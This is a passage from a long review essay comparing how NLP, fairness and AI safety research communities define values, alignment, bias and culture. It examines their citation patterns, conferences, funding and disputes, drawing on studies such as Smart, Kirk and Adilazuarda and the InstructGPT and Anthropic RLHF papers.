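Two reviews that didn't start from RLHF papers reached similar conclusions. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) searched a general database for computer science papers up to November 2023 and analysed 172 of them. About a quarter of these cite Bostrom, so the collection is closer to the older worry about controlling powerful machines. The review found that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and that definitions of value alignment were often shallow or missing, even though the reviewers had tried to select papers that offered one. However, a single person coded the papers, and the review gives no percentage to compare with the 79%.

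McKinlay and colleagues propose distinguishing values, which are the most general, from goals, which apply values to a situation, and preferences, which rank particular options. For example, a doctor may value honesty, have the goal of explaining a diagnosis today, and prefer a blunt letter to a vague one. Someone who sees only which letter the doctor chose can't infer the value behind the choice, because the doctor may have just liked the shorter letter.

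In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), Shen, Knearem and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers from NLP, machine learning and human-computer interaction. They found that researchers used different goals of alignment interchangeably, and that many wrote about "humans" without naming a group. To separate the goals, they used Gabriel's distinction between following a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed desires, interests and values. For example, if a man who wants to quit smoking keeps buying cigarettes, an assistant that follows his revealed preferences will order more, while one that follows his informed desires, meaning what he would want if he were rational and informed, will not. Neither approach determines what the assistant should do if his smoking harms other people, which is a question about values.

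Given these reviews, vague definitions are probably common in alignment research, not just in Smart and colleagues' sample. It is less clear whether this is a fault. Burns and colleagues (2023), whom Smart and colleagues quote, wrote that there was "no need to solve human values" before aligning a model that could help with alignment research. If researchers want a method that makes a model follow any given set of preferences, they can develop it before they have a theory of value. But this assumes that engineers can finish the technical part first and add the values afterwards, which Gabriel doubts.

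### "Alignment" as an empty signifier

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, extended the complaint to the word "alignment". The political theorist Ernesto Laclau used "empty signifier" for a term with no fixed meaning that can unite people because each group gives it its own meaning. Almost nobody objects to AI "aligned with human values", but Kirk and colleagues found researchers using the phrase to mean agreement with people's standards, wants, motives, intentions, communication norms or idealised preferences, among other things.

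The vagueness can't survive contact with a dataset, because someone has to tell the raters what to do. Kirk and colleagues sort datasets by two choices:

- **What to judge.** Raters may get a broad question ("Which answer is better?") or specific traits, such as honesty or harmlessness.
- **Who defines it.** Under a *prescriptive* approach, the researchers write detailed guidelines and treat disagreement as noise. Under a *descriptive* approach, raters apply their own understanding, and their disagreement is part of what the researchers want to learn.

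A missing definition can therefore be deliberate. In one of the four papers that Smart and colleagues started from, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic asked for helpful and harmless answers and wrote that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". This was a design choice, so it should not be counted as a failure to define values. But if the raters supply the definition, it depends on who they are, and Kirk and colleagues object that the resulting dataset, which is widely used, took no account of the raters' identity. In a descriptive project, not naming the group whose values are being described is a more serious omission than leaving out a definition.

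Some researchers mix the approaches without noticing. Kirk and colleagues quote an early OpenAI paper in which Ziegler and colleagues call the evaluation of summaries "subjective" and, on the same page, consider averaging away the "noise" in people's judgments. If the judgments are subjective, some of that noise is difference of opinion rather than error.

The prescriptive and descriptive approaches come from NLP, where Röttger and colleagues proposed them for datasets on subjects such as hate speech. Kirk and colleagues credit that work, and Röttger, who co-wrote both papers, carried the approaches from one topic to the other. Kirk and colleagues also point out that modelling disagreement, documenting datasets and replacing the majority vote were already established practice elsewhere in NLP.

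### "Bias" and "culture" in NLP

NLP researchers had a similar argument about "bias" three years earlier. Blodgett and colleagues searched for papers with "bias" or "fairness" among their keywords, kept those about social groups, and followed citations in both directions, which gave them 146 papers. They found that 16% gave vague reasons or none for studying bias, and 32% stated no apparent ethical concern and often focused on system performance.

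Researchers have used "racial bias" to describe very different behaviours, including a model that associated African American names with unpleasant words and a detector that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The associations harm the people being written about, while the detector harms the people who wrote the tweets, so a fix for one problem won't necessarily help with the other.

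Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 on culture in language models and reported that none explicitly defined "culture". That is a slight overstatement. They list Hershcovich and colleagues among the papers they reviewed and credit them with one of the field's richer accounts of culture. But most researchers went straight to a dataset, so Adilazuarda and colleagues inferred the working definition from the data. They call these stand-ins *proxies*:

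- **Demographic proxies** determine whose culture a study covers. The commonest were region (37 papers) and language (35), with both in 17. Regions can be as poor a match for cultures as languages are, since a dataset for France may treat a Breton farmer and a Parisian student as one culture.
- **Semantic proxies** determine which part of culture it covers. Of 55 papers with such a proxy, 25 dealt only with emotions and values. Food, names and kinship got much less attention, or none.

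Researchers may study values so often because existing surveys supply the questions. The World Values Survey, for example, includes a question on whether it is ever justifiable to claim government benefits without being entitled to them. When researchers compare a model with such a survey, as Arora and colleagues did, they in effect define a country's values as its residents' answers to a questionnaire. In RLHF, values are in effect the raters' choices between pairs of answers. Each community has a working definition of values, but it is usually implied by the method of measurement rather than stated in the text.

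Adilazuarda and colleagues regard the use of proxies as "wholly sensible", since culture is too broad to measure directly, and mainly ask researchers to state which ones they use. They are more troubled by the choice of proxies, because researchers tend to study the social divisions that matter in Western debates about diversity and neglect others, such as caste.

*Cultural Authenticity* (2026) still describes definitions of culture in NLP as broad and often inconsistent. It compares models with the expectations of people from the cultures concerned, using a survey of 5,629 participants in 13 countries. This gives those people some say over which parts of their culture matter, although the paper still uses countries as proxies for cultures.

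### Did the reviewers know of each other?

These papers only partly support the conclusion that each of the three communities discovered its central term to be undefined. Both NLP reviews cover largely the same field, and only Adilazuarda and colleagues examined cross-cultural research as such. Smart and colleagues wrote partly as outside critics of alignment. The complaints also differ. Blodgett and colleagues objected mainly to missing explanations of why a behaviour is harmful, Adilazuarda and colleagues to unstated proxies, and Smart and colleagues to an unexamined theory. Undefined central terms are probably common in many sciences, so finding three of them is weak evidence that these fields are unusual.

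The citations are mixed:

| Review | Central term | Earlier reviews it cites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blodgett and colleagues (2020) | Bias | None of the others existed |
| Kirk and colleagues (2023) | Alignment | Not Blodgett and colleagues, but NLP work on rater disagreement |
| Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) | Culture | Blodgett and colleagues, for a "similar" situation |
| Smart and colleagues (2026) | Values | Kirk and colleagues, but neither of the NLP reviews |

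Adilazuarda and colleagues used Geertz's distinction between thick and thin description to criticise how NLP papers treat culture. Two years later, Smart and colleagues used it to criticise how alignment papers treat values, without mentioning the earlier paper. The later study isn't strictly a rediscovery, because its findings concern values rather than culture, but the collections of papers the two reviewed overlap. Both include a 2023 paper by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic on global opinions in language models, which the earlier review treats as research on culture and the later one as research on alignment.

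The missing citation was a modest loss. The idea of a proxy would have suited Smart and colleagues' main finding, since preferences stand in for values in much the same way that countries stand in for cultures. They could then have asked the practical question of how much a given proxy leaves out, without having to show that RLHF researchers believe in an economic theory of human nature.

### Terms that partly match

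Such overlaps are hard to find because the communities use different terms, and a search for only one term could miss most of the relevant work. Suppose two raters disagree about whether a chatbot should encourage a teenager to defy her parents. An NLP researcher may call this *human label variation* and publish both labels. A fairness researcher may ask whether one rater belongs to a group that the majority regularly outvotes. An AI safety researcher may call it *diverse preferences*, a phrase in the title of a 2022 paper by Bakker and colleagues, or attribute it to *hidden context*, Siththaranjan and colleagues' (2023) term for information that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data.

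| NLP | Fairness and ethics | AI safety | Where the match is partial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human label variation | Annotator identity | Diverse preferences | Label variation also covers ambiguous items, which have nothing to do with differences in values. Identity explains only some disagreement. |
| Human label variation | Annotator identity | Hidden context | Hidden context is a possible cause of disagreement, while label variation is the disagreement itself. One rater can also have different hidden contexts on different days. |
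| Culture, by country or language | Social group | "Human values" | Fairness researchers mostly study how models treat a group, not what its members value. "Human values" often refers to no group at all. |
| Cultural misalignment | Incorrect value encoding | Reward misspecification | A reward can match its designers' intentions perfectly and still reflect only the designers' values. |
| Survey of values | Participatory design | Preference learning | Participants in a design process can change the question. Survey respondents and raters usually can only answer it. |

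## Who cites whom

A citation is better evidence of exchange than a shared co-author or vocabulary, because it shows that someone knew of a particular work and chose to credit it. Nobody seems to have published a large citation study of research on value pluralism. The nearest substitutes are a study of safety and ethics papers, several studies of NLP as a whole, and the reference lists of individual papers.

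### References between safety and ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to check the full text of 3,536 papers from their ethics and safety collections for references to the other field. They report that 75% of the ethics papers never refer to safety research and 60% of the safety papers never refer to ethics research.

The model also gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for engagement with the other field's positions and one for how far it combines the two fields' concepts. A paper that only cites the other field in passing gets a 2 for engagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call a paper "disengaged" if both scores are below 3, which was true of 95.4% of the papers. Even among papers that refer to the other field, about 84% on the ethics side and 87% on the safety side were disengaged.

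The study describes disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage, but its scores can't show that the disengagement is deliberate. A safety paper about hidden triggers in image classifiers probably leaves out discrimination because it is about something else. It would help to compare the scores with how often papers in either field refer to any neighbouring field, but the study has no such baseline.

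The labels are also not very reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures partly measure how persuasive those reasons were. Neither pair of figures measures agreement on the yes-or-no question used to calculate the 75% and the 60%.

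The averages probably overstate how far apart the fields are in research on values. Of the 91 papers that engage closely with the other field, 27 (30%) deal with learning rewards from people and 28 (31%) with moral reasoning, while each topic appears in only about 10% of the disengaged papers. Robustness to attack is a topic of 20% of the disengaged papers but of none of the 91. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the fields meet most directly in work on value alignment.

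In 32 of the 91 papers, the researchers mainly reject the other field's framing, for instance by questioning whether anyone can combine contested values into a single target for alignment. These papers would still count as exchange in a citation count, and arguably they should, since critics have to know the work they criticize.

### How inward-looking is NLP?

*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 77,000 papers from the main NLP archive and the 3.1 million citations in them. The share of NLP's citations that went to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. This rise does not necessarily mean that the field closed itself off, because by 2022 NLP had only reached the average for the 23 fields in the study, and in 1980 there was much less NLP research to cite.

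The share of citations in NLP papers that went to computer science, which here includes NLP, rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Over the whole period, linguistics received less than 8%, and mathematics and psychology less than 3% each.

Wahle and colleagues summarise this with a diversity index. If p_f is the share of citations that go to field f, then

index = 1 − Σ p_f²,

which is 0 when every citation goes to one field and approaches 1 when citations are spread evenly over many. They report a fall from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. The second number is about what one would expect, since a field that gives 83% of its citations to computer science can't score above 1 − 0.83², or 0.31. But they also report an index of 0.57 for all of NLP's outgoing citations together, 81.8% of which went to computer science, and that share would limit the index to 0.33. Perhaps they used different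 categories for the two calculations. The plain percentages are safer.

More importantly, the index barely measures exchange between the three communities that study models' values, because most AI safety research and much fairness research counts as computer science. An NLP researcher who replaced ten citations to linguists with ten to safety papers would usually lower the index. So the study supports the complaint that NLP researchers have moved away from linguistics and the social sciences, but it can't show whether they read alignment research.

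The result also depends on how one sorts papers into disciplines. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) describes NLP's citations as concentrated in areas such as linguistics, cognitive neuroscience and experimental psychology, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 83% for computer science.

Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, studied citations within computer science. They extracted 138,049 citations between papers from eight NLP venues, four computer vision conferences and one machine learning conference, NeurIPS, and compared them with a baseline in which researchers cite papers from the collection at random. In 2022–2024, NLP papers cited other NLP papers 1.99 times as often as they would have at random, while NeurIPS papers cited NLP papers only 0.38 times as often.

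Such ratios are hard to compare, because NLP makes up 41% of the collection and could not exceed 2.4 even if it cited nothing else. Multiplying each ratio by the cited group's share of the collection gives approximate percentages (the figure for NLP citing NeurIPS is what remains after the other two):

| Citing papers | To NLP | To NeurIPS | To vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLP | 82% | 16% | 2% |
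| NeurIPS | 16% | 65% | 19% |
| Vision | 5% | 32% | 63% |

NLP is the most inward-looking of the three on these numbers, but the selection of venues exaggerates this. The count excludes NLP researchers' citations of papers from ICML and ICLR, the other large machine learning conferences, and the collection also leaves out the main fairness conferences. Random choice is also a very weak baseline, since researchers who study translation have little reason to cite work on reconstructing three-dimensional scenes.

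*Citation Amnesia*, a 2024 follow-up by Wahle and the same four colleagues, reports that NLP researchers increasingly draw on fewer fields and a narrower range of publication years. If a 2022 paper from another community doesn't cite a 2015 NLP paper, the reason may be the divide between the communities or just the older paper's age.

### Two reference lists from 2022

The reference lists of individual papers allow a more specific test. One can check whether papers from one community cite well-known works from another that were already public when the papers were written. No paper cites everything relevant, so the test also needs to check, as a control, whether the same papers cite well-known works from their own community.

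Two natural candidates from spring 2022 are the InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Both teams trained a model on people's choices between answers, so research on disagreement among raters was relevant to both.

Five such works were public by then. Aroyo and Welty (2015) questioned whether crowdsourced labels reflect a single truth. Sap and colleagues studied racial bias in hate speech detection (2019) and linked judgments of toxicity to raters' attitudes (2022, online since late 2021). Davani and colleagues (2022, online since 2021) modelled each rater separately, and Gordon and colleagues (February 2022) let developers choose a "jury" of raters. Plank's paper on human label variation came out in November 2022, too late to be counted.

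The control consists of four works on alignment: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei and colleagues (2016), the paper by Christiano and colleagues (2017) that brought learning from human comparisons into modern deep learning, Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), and Gabriel's article on values and alignment (2020).

| Work | Topic | Cited by Ouyang and colleagues | Cited by Bai and colleagues |
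| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aroyo and Welty (2015) | Rater disagreement | No | No |
| Sap and colleagues (2019) | Rater disagreement | No | No |
| Sap and colleagues (2022) | Rater disagreement | No | No |
| Davani and colleagues (2022) | Rater disagreement | No | No |
| Gordon and colleagues (2022) | Rater disagreement | No | No |
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Alignment | No | Yes |
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Alignment | Yes | No |
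| Russell (2019) | Alignment | No | No |
| Gabriel (2020) | Alignment | Yes | No |

The two papers make three of the eight possible citations to work on alignment and none of the ten to work on rater disagreement. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because three citations placed at random among the 18 possible places would all fall in the alignment rows about 7% of the time (56 of 816 combinations). The two reference lists also aren't independent, since Bai and colleagues cite Ouyang and colleagues. Both papers come from American AI companies and are included because they are famous, so they may not resemble ordinary alignment papers. The comparison also covers only citations made by alignment papers, so it can't show whether NLP researchers neglected alignment research.

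The result also depends on the choice of works, and would look quite different for fairness research than for research on rater disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues cite about 90 works, at least 16 of which mention bias or fairness in the title. They cite both Blodgett and colleagues' critique of bias research and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bai and colleagues cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models, and BBQ, a test for social bias. So the gap, if there is one, concerns how people label data more than harm to social groups.

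### Why an absent citation proves little

The most surprising "No" in the table is in the control, where Bai and colleagues do not cite Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, although their whole method descends from it. They knew about the paper, since Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote it and also worked on the Anthropic project, and their acknowledgements thank Christiano for feedback on the draft. Instead, they cite later papers that use the method, including one on summarising text that Christiano co-wrote.

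Research on rater disagreement could have reached both teams in a similarly indirect way. Both cite Google's 2022 paper on LaMDA, a chat model. Its many authors include Lora Aroyo, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Mark Díaz, who have all published on rater disagreement or raters' identities. Both also cite two papers that Maarten Sap co-wrote. One of those the OpenAI team cites argues that attempts to make language models less toxic can marginalise minority voices, a concern close to that of his 2019 paper.

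Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI thank Paul Röttger, Bertie Vidgen and Su Lin Blodgett for commenting on their approach, which is direct evidence of contact. Blodgett led the critique of bias research, and Röttger developed the distinction between prescriptive and descriptive labelling. Laudel found many such contacts in her interviews.

The section "Who are we aligning to?" in the InstructGPT paper has no citations. In it, Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can follow the preferences of particular groups. In the next section they suggest, also without a citation, having several people judge each example to find out where raters disagree. NLP researchers had already made the second suggestion. But Ouyang and colleagues present both ideas as possible next steps, not discoveries, so it would be unfair to call this a rediscovery just because a citation is missing. Readers probably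 lose the most from the omission, because they aren't pointed to existing research on what to do with several judgments of the same example.

A citation, like co-authorship, shows contact between fields, but its absence can have many causes. Missing citations are informative only when they recur across many papers on the same point, especially when a researcher claims to be the first to make it.

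### Surveys and datasets since 2023

Alignment research did cite the literature on raters soon after the InstructGPT paper. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey by Casper and colleagues, appeared about 16 months later. It cites Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz's 2021 paper on publishing each annotator's labels, and work by Kumar and colleagues on classifying toxic content "for a diversity of perspectives". It also cites papers on whether trained agents will seek power, a classic safety concern.

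Papers that introduce datasets cite a similar mixture of work. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen et al., 2023) introduced ValuePrism, a dataset about the human values at stake in different situations. The paper cites DICES, a dataset built to capture how raters' judgments about safety differ; *Constitutional AI*, in which Anthropic researchers train a model with feedback from another model; and the European Values Study, the kind of survey that cross-cultural researchers use.

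Two literatures cited in the same list may not have influenced a paper equally, or at all. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams et al., 2025) mentions the proposal for pluralistic alignment, benchmarks for "cultural pluralism" and datasets on the preferences of social groups in a single sentence of its overview of earlier work. That sentence shows that Adams and colleagues knew of the cultural benchmarks, but their alignment method could have been the same if they had not.

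When Ouyang and colleagues cite Gabriel, they repeat his list of possible goals for alignment, quote his call for fair principles, and then explain that they aligned their model to the user's inferred intention "for simplicity". A reader can tell what they took from him and what they left out. In a citation count, this discussion has the same weight as a single name in a list of six citations.

Surveys from 2026 discuss the relationship more openly. Wu and Bodhwani, who reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics, compare pluralistic alignment with perspectivist NLP, which keeps and models each rater's judgment. They write that the two areas share a foundation but address different questions. Perspectivists want to preserve disagreement in the data and predict it, while researchers in pluralistic alignment have to decide what a model should do about it. In their view, perspectivist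 work can supply evidence for pluralistic alignment.

They cite two works when they introduce perspectivist NLP, whereas *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) organises more than 110 works on rater disagreement. Citing a survey or two in place of a hundred papers is normal, so citation counts between fields tend to underestimate what researchers know.

The choice of survey also matters. Xu and Jurgens point out that a 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues based its account of disagreement on six datasets, mostly for relatively objective tasks such as identifying parts of speech, and explicitly left out subjectivity. An alignment researcher who relied on that survey could cite NLP's work on disagreement and still miss the research on how raters' identities and values affect their judgments.

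Xu and Jurgens also note that rating answers on a scale and choosing between two answers capture related but different judgments. They cite alignment research here, a 2025 paper by Dsouza and Kovatchev that makes the same point about RLHF. Some of the disagreement in the data used to build a reward model may therefore come from the form of the question rather than from people's values.

Some critics still describe alignment research as closed. Smart and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which Ahmed, one of their co-authors, and others complain that the AI safety community does not engage with work outside its own ideology and disciplines. This complaint fits the five empty rows from 2022 better than the surveys and datasets published since, and Smart and colleagues themselves describe a recent "pluralist turn" in alignment research. But these later papers are mostly about pluralism or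 the limits of human feedback, so their authors had a reason to look for research on disagreement. A team that uses RLHF to make a model better at writing code has much less reason to look for that research and may still cite none of it.

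## Venues, funding and publishing habits

Researchers mostly hear about work outside their specialty at the conferences they attend and on the websites their colleagues read. For years the NLP, fairness and AI safety communities attended different conferences and read different websites, partly for practical reasons and partly because they distrusted each other.

### Where each community publishes

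NLP researchers publish mainly at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its regional branches, and at EMNLP, a sister conference on empirical methods. Smaller groups meet at workshops, which are short events attached to conferences but select their own papers. Cross-cultural researchers have had C3NLP since 2023, and perspectivists have had NLPerspectives since 2022. The NLPerspectives organisers invite work on fairness and participatory methods in their 2026 call for papers, *The 5th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP*. They cite a 2024 paper by Sorensen and colleagues alongside Plank's paper on human label variation, but don't mention alignment or AI safety.

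Fairness researchers gained two conferences in 2018: FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, on AI, ethics and society. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, acknowledges that safety research often appears first as preprints, posted online before peer review. It also describes the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum as central to discussion in parts of the field.

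However, safety researchers now publish much more at other fields' conferences than they used to. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had a language model sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. Their definition is narrower than Roytburg and Miller's because it leaves out general robustness.

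They also report that 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at machine learning and NLP conferences, and only 63 papers at FAccT, AIES and a smaller ethics conference, EAAMO. This is weak evidence of separation because the ethics conferences are so small. If safety researchers had spread their papers over the ten conferences in proportion to size, 97.5% would have gone to machine learning and NLP. Safety papers make up 3.7% of the papers at the ethics conferences (63 of 1,708) and 3.1% of those elsewhere (2,119 of 67,582). One might expect safety papers to make up a much larger share at an AI ethics conference than at a general one, so the fields are probably somewhat separate, but far less than the 97.1% suggests.

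About 72% of the safety papers at these conferences are on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 are mainly about control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the concerns that most distinguish AI safety from neighbouring fields. Silva and Oduro treat this as a sign that the field rarely studies the catastrophes it warns about. It seems more likely that researchers publish much of this work in company reports, preprints and forum posts, which the study didn't count.

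### Reasons for avoiding academic venues

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* collects safety researchers' own explanations for the field's insularity. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds a large part of AI safety research, but the article is quite critical of the field.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tended to give him three reasons for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. The first reason matters most here, because people who think they already know everyone relevant are unlikely to look for a decade of NLP research on raters.

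Others say conference publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers.

Online forums set safety research apart more than preprints, which can't explain the separation because machine learning researchers of all kinds post them to save time. The forums offer quick and detailed discussion, but to join the Alignment Forum a newcomer has to win the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. An NLP researcher with a long record on rater disagreement could post on LessWrong but would still have to earn that trust to join the Alignment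 Forum.

Most academics also dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until recently, according to Krueger. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. LessWrong also hosts posts about transhumanism and what Transformer calls "techno-eugenics", which added to the suspicion. Peer review had its own problems. Reviewing is unpaid and tedious, and overworked reviewers increasingly hand it to ChatGPT, a practice that the machine learning conference ICML has condemned.

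Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors, and the companies that own such models don't let outsiders inspect them. Many researchers concluded that they had to work in industry to get access, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. Those who joined could not always publish freely. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed drafts, mostly out of concern for appearances, and that this influenced which projects people took on.

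Transformer reports that NLP researchers are frustrated with newcomers to "mechanistic interpretability", the study of models' internal workings, who they think ignore academic venues and therefore "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. The complaint is not about research on values, but the same habit could lead to rediscoveries there too.

Peer review alone probably would not have closed the gap in the two reference lists from 2022. OpenAI's paper was reviewed at NeurIPS and Anthropic's remained a preprint, yet both left out the same research on raters. Two papers are limited evidence, but reviewers at a machine learning conference usually work in machine learning themselves, so they are likely to miss the same literature as the authors.

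### An ethnography of AI safety

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied these habits as a culture in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They argue that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups' common interests included existential risk, effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good) and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority).

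The researchers examined four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They illustrate how these fit together with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings. The student's friends, career and reading list all come from the same community. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the study found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which together create a risk that everyone thinks alike.

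Interviewed by Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field heavily. She wanted to know how outsiders encountered the community. Some, she said, were computer science professors who used a grant to buy a semester free of teaching without looking into the ideas behind the money. She said she and her colleagues also saw forum users advise each other to play down connections with effective altruism, and she contrasted this with the disclosures expected when the tobacco industry funds research.

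The study gives a plausible account of how a community can sustain itself without much outside contact. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities, so they can't show that safety researchers are more insular than fairness or NLP researchers. Jargon and reputation matter in most fields, and NLP researchers also meet at their own workshops.

The study itself appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, which Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited for papers about power in AI that had struggled to get published. They told Hendrix that earlier reviewers, even at interdisciplinary computing venues, had objected to papers for mentioning power or sounding negative about the community. So the contributors reviewed each other's work. This was understandable, but it meant that researchers who criticized AI safety as a closed circle also relied on reviewers who broadly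 agreed with them.

### Who pays for the research

Coefficient Giving has awarded more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups that work on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer. Donors with ties to effective altruism also pay for much of the training of new safety researchers, partly because American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. Funders, non-profits and companies are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the people involved also live together or date each other. This makes it easy for them to collaborate, but someone who studies dialects at a university elsewhere is unlikely to meet them by chance.

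AI safety research is becoming less dependent on a single donor. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of funding and publications posted on LessWrong, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes in Britain, Canada and elsewhere began to support the field. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. The analysis reports that interpretability gets some 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. Most of that gap probably arises because AI companies employ many interpretability researchers, whose salaries aren't grants.

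Fairness research has had different funders. In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. This is close to Coefficient Giving's total, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Coefficient Giving's counts grants made, while the foundations' was a pledge without a timetable.

### The dispute over present and future harms

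Many fairness researchers believe that attention to future catastrophes comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms. Hanna and Bender (2023), in *Scientific American*, accuse AI companies of distracting regulators with imaginary scenarios. An essay in *Noema* raises the same concern about the public and other AI researchers, and says the neglected problems include surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. It argues that attention is finite and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it.

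*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps in the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. According to the argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

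Uuk and colleagues accept that investment soared, with funding for generative AI rising nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the growing fear, and they point out that more money could also support work on present harms. They add that many academics and politicians with no financial stake signed the same public warning about extinction in 2023 as the executives did. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so this is partly a reply from the safety side. It shows that the critics haven't established cause and effect, but not that there is no distraction.

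Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about AI's existential risks makes the public less concerned about its immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Only the second experiment showed any sign of distraction, with readers of those headlines rating the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale (adjusted p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, they rated it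 0.11 points higher, a difference that was not significant.

Reading five headlines once only weakly approximates years of news coverage. The result also concerns the public's worries, whereas many critics worry about money and legislation. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same point and notes that institutions could shift their agendas even if individuals don't.

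The evidence on institutions is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after months of public warnings about extinction, but it also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later concentrated on extreme risks. In research, Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 (4.6% of all papers at the ten conferences) and 1,213 in 2025 (6.0%). Ethics research therefore grew even as safety overtook it, although it might have grown faster if safety had not become so popular.

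Ahmed says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that far more funding goes to the view that artificial general intelligence will solve social problems than to reducing everyday harms. She gives no figures. If she is counting investment in building such systems, the gap must be enormous, but most of that money doesn't pay for safety research either.

Silva and Oduro have better evidence for neglect than for displacement. Only eight of their 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, and none names Black communities. They concede that part of the divide comes from their own definitions, which assign most research on social bias in language models to ethics. Still, their safety category for evaluating harm and trustworthiness explicitly includes biased outputs, and they found that race was not a central or substantial topic in any of its 91 papers.

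The tone of the dispute may have discouraged contact between fairness and safety researchers. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the ideas behind AI safety to eugenics. On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called superhuman AI "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination" when a journalist asked him about risks that Gebru had described. Nobody seems to have measured how much such remarks affect whom researchers read or work with.

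### Joint venues since 2024

Several newer events aim to bring the communities together, or at least use the vocabulary of more than one.

| Event | Place and date | Connection to AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety | ECAI, Santiago de Compostela, October 2024 | Part of the name |
| Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) | NeurIPS, 14 December 2024 | A stated aim is dialogue between safety and fairness researchers |
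| Pluralistic Alignment, first workshop | NeurIPS, 14 December 2024 | Some organisers and papers from alignment research |
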